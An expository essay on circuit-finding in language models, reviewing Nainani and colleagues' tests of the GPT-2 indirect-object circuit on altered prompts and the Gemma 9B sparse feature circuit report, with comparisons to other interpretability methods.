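# What Jatin Nainani's work suggests about the robustness and scalability of circuits in language models

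## Circuits, how they are tested, and Nainani's two studies

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. Much of this work concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Listing what each part represents would not explain such a task, because many behaviours arise from parts interacting across layers, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

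Jatin Nainani is an interpretability researcher and an engineer at the chip company NVIDIA. Nainani studied for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst from 2023 to 2025, and in October and November 2024 was a research trainee in MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme in Berkeley. *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, a later paper by Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, applies the same methods to models of protein sequences.

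In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) asked whether a circuit found with one prompt format still explains the model when the format changes. They found that the model reused the circuit's parts, but that the circuit on its own scored better than the full model. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers can find circuits of interpretable units in a much larger model with simpler methods than earlier work used, and reported finding some very small ones. Both studies build on a procedure for finding and testing circuits that is easiest to explain with a single, much-studied example.

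### A circuit for choosing between two names

GPT-2 small is an early language model from OpenAI. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block called an MLP. At every token position the model keeps a running sum of activations, the residual stream, which every head and MLP reads from and adds to. An MLP works on one position at a time, while an attention head moves information between positions. At each position, the head forms a query, compares it with the keys of the tokens so far, and copies information from the tokens whose keys match best. Researchers say the head "attends to" those tokens.

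In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how this model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They named the task indirect object identification (IOI). The correct answer, "Mary", is the indirect object (IO), and "John" is the subject (S), which occurs twice, as S1 and S2. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured success by the logit difference, the model's raw score for IO minus its score for S. Over 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the model scored IO above S 99.3% of the time.

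A simple algorithm solves these prompts: find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads implement it.

In the prompt about John and Mary, two Previous Token heads record at "and", the word right after the first "John", that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", three Duplicate Token heads attend back to the first and write its position into the residual stream. Four Induction heads, also active at the second "John", supply the same information by attending to "and", which the Previous Token heads have marked as following a "John". The residual stream at the second "John" then contains the information that the name has occurred before, and where.

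The rest happens at the final word, "to", where the model must produce its answer. Four S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and carry forward the information that the name is repeated. Their output alters the queries of three Name Mover heads, which then attend less to both occurrences of "John". A Name Mover copies whatever name it attends to, which is now mostly "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately. When given a name, each Name Mover put it among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

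That accounts for 16 heads. Two more, the Negative Name Movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes. The last eight are Backup Name Movers, which do little copying until someone disables the three main Name Movers.

### Patching and ablation

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a form of activation patching. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the basic technique as three runs of the model. The clean run processes the original prompt and stores every activation. The corrupt run processes an altered prompt that lacks the information the task needs. For IOI, this prompt has three unrelated names, none repeated, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". In the third run, the researcher reruns one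 of the prompts, replaces one part's activation with the one from the other prompt, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Putting a corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary, while the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

For IOI the team used a refinement called path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They found the Name Movers by patching the direct route from each head to the output. They then found the S-Inhibition heads by patching the routes into the Name Movers' queries, and the Duplicate Token and Induction heads by going back one more step.

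To test the circuit as a whole, researchers instead remove everything outside it and check whether the model can still do the task. Setting the other heads' outputs to zero is crude, because later parts of the model may rely on their usual level. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a head's activation with its average over a reference set, here prompts from the same template with three different names. The average keeps what those prompts share, such as the grammar, but removes information about which names occur. The choice of reference set matters a good deal, because averaging over ordinary IOI prompts, in which one name always repeats, would have preserved information about the repetition that the circuit has to detect.

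The circuit's 26 heads run with every MLP intact, and the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The circuit therefore describes only what the attention heads contribute to the task.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Circuits are usually scored by faithfulness, which is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. The IOI circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so its faithfulness is 87%. The ideal is 100%, and a higher score is also a mismatch because the circuit then performs better than the model it is supposed to describe.

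Some researchers first subtract the score of an empty circuit, one with every node ablated, from both numbers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, did this for the same 26 heads and got 0.956 under mean ablation. When they replaced the activations of heads outside the circuit with activations from individual three-name prompts instead of averages, the score fell to 0.644. Faithfulness therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit, so comparing scores across papers that ablate differently is risky.

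A faithful circuit can also leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits side by side, either of which can do the job. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. Completeness is meant to catch this. Wang and colleagues remove the same set of parts, K, from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compare the average logit differences F that remain:

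|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

For a complete circuit, this gap is small whichever parts of the circuit K contains. The Backup Name Movers show why the test is needed. When the team disabled all three Name Movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. With the backups included, the circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst possible K found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had comparable faithfulness, so comparing faithfulness alone would not have distinguished the two circuits.

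Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) use a simpler check in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They remove the whole circuit from the model and measure the remaining performance, which should ideally be zero. This takes less compute than searching over subsets, and it would reveal the twin circuit in the example above.

### From heads to features

Even a well-tested circuit of heads can be hard to interpret, because heads are polysemantic, meaning that one head does several unrelated jobs. Earlier researchers knew Induction heads, for example, for continuing a repeated sequence by predicting whatever followed last time, but in the IOI circuit their output serves as a pointer to the first "John". A label such as "Induction head" describes part of what the head does, and the part that matters may change with the task.

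Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a finer unit. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites a model's activation x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a fixed direction, and its unit is called a latent. f(x) is how strongly that latent is active, and it is zero for most latents. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training rewards a small ε and few active latents, in the hope that each latent will stand for one concept, such as a plural noun. Human raters in the study by Marks and colleagues found latents significantly easier to interpret than single neurons.

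To build circuits out of latents, Marks and colleagues start from pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and a metric m, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The importance of a latent a is its indirect effect, the change in the metric when the latent alone takes the value it would have on the other input:

IE = m(clean input, with a set to its patched value) − m(clean input)

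Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every latent, and there are far too many latents for that. Attribution patching approximates the effect by multiplying the gradient of the metric with respect to each latent (how fast the metric changes as the latent changes) by the difference between the latent's two values. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the latents. But the estimate treats the metric as changing linearly with each latent, so an important latent scores near zero if the metric is flat at the starting point. Integrated gradients reduces the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values; Marks and colleagues use ten. They average each latent's score over the dataset, keep every latent whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value, and do the same for the connections.

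On subject-verb agreement, feature circuits of about 100 nodes explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a very small model, and about 500 nodes did so for Gemma-2-2B. Circuits of neurons needed roughly 1,500 and 50,000 nodes to explain half of the performance. This comparison somewhat overstates the latents' advantage, because the feature circuits also contain error nodes. An error node carries the leftover term ε(x), which the method adds back so that the model's behavior doesn't change. Nobody can interpret this term, and it may carry a lot of information. In one layer of the protein model that Nainani and colleagues studied, the error node alone kept the score for one protein at 0.59, compared with 0.86 for the untouched input. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that error nodes also create a perverse incentive, because the worse the SAE is, the more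 information passes through the error node and the fewer latents the circuit appears to need.

The Gemma post also objects to scoring latents one at a time. Suppose either of two latents is enough to produce the right answer. Changing only one makes little difference, so both score low and the threshold discards both, although the model needs at least one.

### A circuit from one template

Nainani and colleagues call a circuit "a formal hypothesis about the problem-solving mechanisms of the full model". "Hypothesis" is an apt word because patching finds only the parts that respond to the differences between two sets of prompts. In the IOI templates, the difference is always one repeated name among two, so patching can't find a part that is used only when something else varies.

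Wang and colleagues ran into this themselves when they tested prompts in which both names repeat. In one, a sentence about Mary's good day comes between the trip to the store and John's gift of milk, so "Mary" also appears twice. The three-step algorithm rules out both names, which leaves it nothing to output. GPT-2 small still ranked the right name above the other about 77% of the time, compared with its usual 99.3%. The circuit would lead one to expect a drop, but 77% is far higher than the algorithm allows.

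A model can also use different circuits for prompts that look alike. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depend heavily on the order of the names, and in a small Pythia model they depend heavily on minor changes of wording. A circuit computed as an average over a dataset mixes these clusters together.

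A difference between two circuits also does not prove that the model uses two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but circuits specific to one set of tokens worked about as well on the others. A circuit diagram may be only one of several that fit the same computation.

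The model's mistakes provide the most direct evidence that a circuit can score well and still leave much unexplained. Zhang and colleagues compared the 26-head circuit with the full GPT-2 small. Under mean ablation, the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those the model gets wrong. They then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the errors if restored. Restoring heads at 63 positions raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts and lowered agreement on the correct ones by 0.41 percentage points. The heads that the original circuit omits at those positions therefore help determine the model's answers.

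## Whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt holds for others

Wang and colleagues tested the full model, but not the circuit, on their prompts with two repeated names, and left the circuit's behaviour to later work. Nainani and colleagues took this up, asking whether the model handles a new prompt format by using the same heads in the same way, the same heads in a different way, or entirely different heads.

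### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

The team wrote two variants of the original format. DoubleIO adds a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that each name occurs twice. TripleIO adds another, such as "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurs three times. The three-step IOI algorithm drops every repeated name, which leaves no name to output in either variant. If it dropped only the most frequent name, it would incorrectly output "John" on TripleIO.

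For each variant, the team wrote 15 templates and generated 200 prompts from them, with the names in either order. They then measured the logit difference of the full model and of the original 26-head circuit, mean-ablating the paths outside the circuit.

| Measure | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference of the full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference of the original circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
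| Faithfulness of the original circuit | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

A logit difference converts directly into odds. At 2.118, the right name is e^2.118, or about 8.3, times as likely as the wrong one. Counting only the two names, the probability of the right one is therefore

8.3 / (8.3 + 1) ≈ 0.89

The same calculation gives 97% for the original prompts and 77% for TripleIO. These figures describe a prompt with the average logit difference, whereas Wang and colleagues reported the share of their own doubled prompts that the model got right.

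When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the indirect object, the model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. The extra text alone does not explain this drop, because inserting a sentence that repeated the subject instead raised the logit difference slightly, to 3.64. So the model has trouble when the right answer is a repeated name, though far less than the algorithm implies.

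The circuit scores slightly higher on TripleIO than on the original prompts, while the model's score falls by almost two thirds. The circuit's faithfulness therefore reaches 2.586. A faithful circuit's score would have fallen along with the model's.

### S2 Hacking

The circuit succeeds because of how it is tested. The IOI circuit specifies both its heads and the token positions where they matter. The Duplicate Token and Induction heads, which detect that a name has occurred before, belong to the circuit only at S2, the second "John". No other name repeats in the original prompts, so Wang and colleagues had no reason to include these heads anywhere else. The test keeps the heads' output at S2 and replaces it with an average at all other positions.

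In a DoubleIO prompt, the other positions include IO2, the second "Mary". The full model therefore receives a repetition signal for each name, while the circuit receives only the one for "John", which is always the wrong answer. The ablation has removed the signal for "Mary", which would have pushed the circuit away from the right answer.

Nainani and colleagues named this effect S2 Hacking and traced it from head to head. For each head, in both the full model and the circuit, they divided attention to the helpful token by attention to the misleading one. The effect starts in head 3.0 (head 0 of layer 3, counting from zero), a Duplicate Token head. This head responds about equally to the two repeated names in the full model, but responds clearly more to "John" in the circuit. Two Induction heads, 5.5 and 5.9, show the same shift. Their output reaches S-Inhibition head 8.6, which splits its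 attention about evenly between S2 and IO2 in the full model but attends more than twice as much to S2 in the circuit. It then steers the Name Movers away from "John", and they copy "Mary".

The full model still usually prefers the right name, partly because of other heads. S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to S2 even without ablation, and head 8.10 also favours it. Much of the suppression therefore falls on "John" in the full model too.

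Tests on the original prompts could not have exposed S2 Hacking, because "John" is the only repeated name in those prompts and so the ablated positions contain no competing signal. The score of 0.895 fairly measures how well the circuit matches the model on those prompts, but it does not reveal that the circuit lacks a connection the model uses when a second name repeats.

### The circuits for the new prompts

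To find out how the full model solves the variants, the team restored some of the ablated paths and checked which ones brought the circuit's score closer to the model's. On DoubleIO, paths from the first "Mary" made little difference, while paths from IO2 gave the best match. Restoring the IO2 paths adds ten edges to the circuit, two for each of the three Duplicate Token heads and the two Previous Token heads. TripleIO needs another ten for the third "Mary". The circuit grows from 110 edges to 120 for DoubleIO and 130 for TripleIO but keeps the same 26 heads.

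The enlarged circuits have logit differences of 1.621 on DoubleIO and 0.974 on TripleIO, for a faithfulness of about 0.77 and 0.79. (The paper's table lists 0.778 for TripleIO, but the logit differences it reports give 0.794.) Both ratios are below the original 0.895, partly because the model's logit differences are smaller on these prompts. The circuits fall short of the model's logit differences by 0.50 and 0.25, compared with 0.37 on the original prompts.

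The paper reports that the new circuits share all their heads with the old one, and 92% and 85% of their edges. This overlap is weak evidence on its own, because a circuit built by extending the old one is bound to contain it. The team got better evidence by repeating the path patching over every head in the model. They found no new Name Movers, and the four known S-Inhibition heads again had the largest effects on the Name Movers' queries. The heads feeding the S-Inhibition heads were also the same, but they now carried a signal from S2 that helps the right answer and one from IO2 that hurts it. This is why adding edges from IO2 lowers the circuit's score towards the model's.

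Nainani and colleagues only partly explain how the model chooses which repeated name to suppress more. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the indirect object is the first name in the prompt. The team traced this to head 2.2, a Previous Token head that attends mainly to whichever name came first. The other Previous Token head, 4.11, treats the two names alike. But Previous Token heads help to flag a name as repeated, so if "Mary" is the indirect object and comes first, the extra attention to "Mary" should increase its suppression and worsen the score. Instead, the score improves. The team leaves a detailed study of this mechanism to future work.

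### Reused heads in an unfaithful circuit

The paper concludes that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well", which is a reasonable description of the heads. GPT-2 small did not switch to a different set of heads for the new prompts, and the attention of most heads in the circuit shifted by no more than about 0.05 between formats.

The paper's abstract counts the circuit's high scores on the variants as generalisation, although the paper itself explains them as a by-product of the knockout procedure. "Generalisation" is a poor description of how the circuit that Wang and colleagues defined, with its particular edges and positions, fares on the variants. Someone who relied on that circuit would wrongly expect the model to be about as sure of its answer on TripleIO as on the original prompts.

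The three-step algorithm does no better. The results fit a looser account in which the model suppresses every repeated name to some degree and the answer depends on how strongly it suppresses each one. But that account does not predict those strengths for a new format. The team had to run the model on the variants and search again to find which edges were missing.

DoubleIO and TripleIO are also mild changes, since each only adds a sentence or two to a familiar template. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already warned that circuits can fail even when the template stays the same. They compared circuit and model by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Over a million pairings of an IOI prompt with a second prompt that supplied the replacement activations, the average divergence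 was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active there. Their test was harsher than the original one, because the replacement prompts could differ in object and place as well as in names. Even so, a circuit for completing year ranges with a later year held up much better. Its worst divergence was 5.31, and in its ten worst cases its top answer still matched the model's.

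### What shared parts reveal about a mechanism

Counting shared heads can miss a change in the information that passes between them, so even an overlap of 26 heads out of 26 does not rule out such a change. Franco and colleagues traced the signals that cause each head to attend where it does, and found that Name Mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small uses different cues depending on the order of the names. When the indirect object is the second name, four heads mark it with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair", which causes head 9.9 to attend to it. When the indirect object comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The team also gave a multilingual model IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and found that the components were largely the same across languages but some of the signals were specific to a language. The feature labels are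 tentative because a language model wrote and judged them, but the measured difference between the signals does not depend on the labels.

Low overlap between circuits can also be misleading. In the largest Pythia model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, three circuits extracted from the same kind of data shared only 21–27% of their edges, yet each worked about as well on the others' test prompts as on its own. Their study of 75 circuits also shows that a lenient test can hide a circuit's weaknesses. A strict test keeps only the edges in the circuit, while a lenient one keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. For the edges common to all their conditions, the lenient test raised accuracy by between 22 and 85 percentage points, depending on the model. They varied how common the tokens were but not the prompt format, so their result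 does not show that circuits transfer across formats. Their circuits also ignore token positions, so this method would not have detected a change like the new paths from IO2.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits that share as few edges as possible. They found two that share only 4.1% of their edges, yet both rank the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Because the search selected for accuracy, either circuit might solve the task in a way that the full model does not, as S2 Hacking does. But the result makes it hard to treat any one successful circuit as the mechanism for the task.

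High overlap between circuits means little without knowing how much the circuits of unrelated tasks overlap. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models. For each example, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest importance scores. They defined a task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of its examples. These circuits were consistent within a task. Depending on the scoring method, a median of 88.6% or 78.4% of the parts selected for one example belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, with a gap of 27 to 29 points,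 but less consistent, with less than 5% of an example's circuit recurring across the task.

This weakens the inference from shared parts to a shared algorithm, but it applies only partly to Nainani's result. Much of the overlap that Li and Subramani found comes from MLP blocks, which make up 14 of the 17 parts common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, whereas the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small consists entirely of attention heads. An earlier result that they cite is a closer comparison. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the IOI circuit shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. If two different tasks can share that many heads, complete overlap between two versions of one task is less surprising.

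Overlap is more informative when it predicts whether the model will succeed. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models attempted the same sums written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. The team identified the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for sums in digits and measured how strongly each sum in words engaged them. When engagement was low, the answer was almost always wrong, and high engagement made a correct answer more likely but far from certain.

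Engaging the shared circuit thus appears nearly necessary for success in the new format, but not sufficient. To check that the link was causal, de Varda and colleagues replaced the activations of these units, which changed the model's preference between answers more on problems it could solve than on those it could not. The method needs no answer key, but a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success as well or better. De Varda and colleagues also caution that the same units could support different computations in different formats. TripleIO is a small example of a model engaging a whole circuit and still doing worse. GPT-2 small uses all 26 heads, but some of them now suppress the right name.

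## Whether feature-level circuits can be found in large models

Latents are a finer unit than attention heads, but finding circuits made of them can require many SAEs. The method of Marks and colleagues needs three in every layer, one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. A model with 80 layers, such as Llama 70B, would need 240, and SAEs placed this densely usually have more parameters in total than the model. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from January 2025, Caples, Nainani and two co-authors used only four SAEs for the whole of Gemma 9B, an open model from Google with about nine billion parameters.

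### Four SAEs in the residual stream

The four SAEs sit in the residual stream, about ten layers apart. Everything that passes from one layer to the next goes through the residual stream. If the model still gives the right answer when only a few latents at layer 20 keep their values, those latents carry all the information about the particular prompt that the later layers need. The same test on an SAE at an attention or MLP output would not show this, because information can bypass that SAE through the residual stream.

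But the residual stream is a running sum, so a latent at layer 20 may represent something the model computed at layer 19 or at layer 2. The circuit therefore shows what information is present at four points in the model, but not how or when the model computed it.

Using so few SAEs also let the team drop error nodes. With many SAEs, the reconstruction errors add up until the model barely works, but with four, the model kept enough of its performance. Without error nodes, all of the circuit's score comes from latents that a person can inspect, and a worse SAE lowers the score instead of inflating it.

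### Learning which latents to keep

The team chose latents with a binary mask, a list that marks each latent at each token position as kept or removed. A removed latent takes its average value at that position. Nobody can try every combination, and gradient descent can't adjust a switch that has only two settings. The team therefore used continuous sparsification, a technique that Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, developed for removing weights from a network. It gives each item i a trainable number sᵢ and turns that number into a soft mask value between 0 and 1:

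mᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−βsᵢ))

At the start β is 1, so an item with s = 0.5 has a mask value of 0.62, and one with s = −0.5 has 0.38. Both are partly on, and training can still move them either way. Training gradually raises β, which pushes the mask values apart. At β = 10 they are 0.993 and 0.007. At the end, every item with a positive s is kept and the rest are removed.

Savarese and colleagues minimise the network's loss plus a penalty on the sum of the mask values. The Gemma report prints no formula for its own version, but its description implies an objective of this form, where F is the logit difference:

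mismatch between F(circuit) and F(model) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + …)

A larger λ produces a smaller circuit. The target is to match the model's score, so a circuit that outperforms the model, as the IOI circuit did on TripleIO, would count as a poor fit. This guards against such circuits only on the kind of prompts used in training.

Choosing latents together also helps when one latent depends on another. A threshold on individual scores may keep a late latent but discard the earlier one that activates it, leaving the late latent "orphaned". When the mask is trained as a whole, the late latent improves the match only if the earlier one is also kept. The team suspects that this is why masks beat integrated gradients. They demonstrated the effect in a toy model but had not yet checked for orphaned latents in Gemma.

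One weakness of joint selection is that the mask could keep one of two redundant latents and leave out the other. One commenter compared the mask to lasso regression, a statistical method with a similar penalty on size, which tends to pick one variable from a strongly interacting group or miss the group altogether.

### Results on four tasks

In two of the tasks, the model predicts the output of Python code. The prompt contains a dictionary of names and ages, or a list of numbers, followed by a line that looks up one entry. If the entry doesn't exist, the right next token is "Traceback", the first word of Python's error message. According to the team, only models with more than two billion parameters can do this. The other tasks are IOI and subject-verb agreement across a clause, as in "The carpenters that the dancers praise", which should continue with "are".

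On every task, masks produced more faithful circuits than integrated gradients with the same number of latents. The gap was small on subject-verb agreement, but on the dictionary task integrated gradients never reached 50% faithfulness. One circuit, for a task not named in the text, reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents.

Mean ablation partly explains why the circuits are so small. The averages preserve whatever all prompts in a template share, so the circuit needs no latent to represent that the prompt is Python code. Mean ablation was chosen for this reason. Twenty latents may be enough to tell the prompts of one template apart, but the model needs far more to do the task without the information the averages supply.

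To test completeness, the team removed five random sets of 14 latents from both a 55-latent circuit for subject-verb agreement and the full model. The two scores mostly fell together. Removing all 55 latents reduced the full model to chance, which is good evidence that the model relies on them. The random sets are weaker evidence, since the IOI circuit also passed a test with random sets before Wang and colleagues searched for the worst possible set. Integrated gradients did slightly better than masks in some of the tests that removed a whole circuit.

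The team also trained ten masks with different penalties on size. The latents in the smaller circuits nearly always reappeared in the larger ones, so the choice of penalty matters little. This does not show that a different set of prompts would yield the same latents.

The method performed badly on IOI, a deliberate stress test. For "Mary" to reach the output, all four SAEs need a latent for "Mary", even if nothing between them alters it. Each additional name in the dataset needs its own latents, so the circuit becomes too large to analyse easily.

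### A dictionary that misleads the model

The dictionary circuit relies heavily on latents that detect duplicate tokens. If the name in the lookup has already appeared, the model returns a value; otherwise, it predicts an error. But these latents respond to any repeated token, not just repeated keys. The team therefore reasoned that looking up a name that appears only as a value should make the model return a value when it should predict an error.

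In the original prompt, "Ethan" is a key with the value 18, and Gemma gives the correct first digit, "1", a probability of 95%. The team then swapped keys and values, making 18 the key and "Ethan" the value. Looking up "Ethan" now causes an error, but Gemma still gives "1" a probability of 66% and "Traceback" only 8%.

This is a success for the circuit, because it helped the team find a mistake that the full model makes. But this is only one prompt, and the text gives no success rate over many. The swap also turned every key into a number, and that alone might confuse the model. Looking up a name that appears nowhere in the swapped dictionary would help separate the two explanations. If "1" were still the top prediction, the duplicate latents would not be the cause.

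### What readers objected to

In the comments under the report, readers asked most of the questions a reviewer would. One asked where the arrows in the circuit diagrams came from, since the method selects latents but doesn't measure connections between them. The authors agreed, explained that the arrows only showed the direction of attention in the architecture, and revised the diagrams.

One reader questioned the novelty of the mask, since an earlier method, Edge Pruning, had already used learned masks to find circuits and the report did not cite it. Another recalled that an older mask method had done no better than its rivals in earlier comparisons. The authors replied that those comparisons measured overlap with circuits found by hand, whereas theirs measured faithfulness and completeness, and that SAE latents might behave differently from heads and MLPs. They had not tested masks on neurons,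 which would have helped to settle whether SAE latents do behave differently.

The hardest objection concerns the skipped layers. A reader pointed out that a single SAE at the last layer could recover the model's output almost perfectly but reveal almost nothing about how the model produced it. The authors accepted that their circuits can miss intermediate steps, but argued that the important representations at a few bottlenecks, and how they change between them, are still informative. They proposed training future SAEs on the difference between the residual stream at, say, layers 10 and 20, so that each SAE would describe only what the model added between those layers. They also acknowledged that they had not compared their four SAEs with a denser arrangement, so their report doesn't show how much the circuits miss by skipping layers.

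The method also requires templated prompts, because it learns a separate mask and average for each token position, which works only if a position plays the same role in every prompt. For ordinary text, the authors expected to need zero ablation and one mask for all positions. They suggested training a classifier to sort tokens into roles, but had not built one.

A reader who reused the released code also found a bug in how it computes the averages that replace removed latents. The code weights each new prompt by the number of batches so far instead of the number of prompts, so some prompts count far too much. In the reader's simulation, the averages were correct on the whole but noisier than they should have been. The bug could therefore add noise to the circuits' scores, though the reader did not know how much.

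### The same layout in a protein model

Nainani and colleagues used widely spaced SAEs again in their 2025 protein study, on a version of the model ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. The SAEs covered the residual stream at eight layers, four layers apart. The task was to predict which parts of a protein, far apart on its chain of amino acids, touch once it folds. The team chose two proteins for which a small change in the input greatly changes the model's prediction. With most of the chain hidden, revealing two more amino acids raised the score for one protein from 0.02 to 0.58, and revealing four more raised it for the other from 0.06 to 0.86.

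The circuit had to preserve 70% of the higher score while all other latents took their values from the failing input. For the first protein, 2,401 pairs of a latent and a token position were enough, or 0.022% of the total. The second needed 1,801, or 0.015%.

These percentages are less impressive than they look because they leave out the error nodes, which the study went back to using along with integrated gradients. At layer 8, the error node alone gave the second protein a score of 0.59, just short of the threshold of 0.6. That left the latents almost nothing to explain, and the team excluded the layer. The problem varies a great deal, though, and at layer 4 the error node alone gave the first protein a score of only 0.027, against a threshold of 0.40.

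Unlike the Gemma report, the protein study measured connections. Latents in an early layer respond to short patterns, such as a particular amino acid two places further along, and path patching showed that they influence later latents that detect protein families. But the team could label only some of what they found. At layer 12, reaching the threshold for the first protein took 50 pairs, 42 of which remained unlabelled.

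### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses a method that takes more compute but covers every layer and includes the connections between features. It replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe steps of computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

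For a given prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns fixed at the values the model produced. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows leading from the prompt to the answer. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it to the most influential parts. They then test the pruned graph by changing features in the original model.

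*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using 30 million features. When the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The Gemma method could reveal a "Texas" latent at one of its four points, but not what produced it.

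Finding feature-level circuits this way requires training a transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate takes about 210 hours on an H100 chip for Gemma 2's two-billion-parameter model and 3,844 hours for the nine-billion one.

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph applies to only one prompt. Error nodes can also hide the crucial part of a computation. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

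Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, which is a serious gap for the tasks in Nainani's work. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reads "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. The IOI circuit is mostly an account of why heads attend where they do, so an attribution graph would miss most of it.

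The substitute can also work differently from the model even where their outputs agree. Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both a small 18-layer model and its substitute, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but they became less similar over further layers.

### Running a method and explaining a model

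Once the transcoders are trained, producing a graph takes little time. The software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lets anyone generate graphs for popular open models, and the developers of the library *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that a graph takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. These times do not include interpreting the graph, which can contain hundreds of nodes even after pruning.

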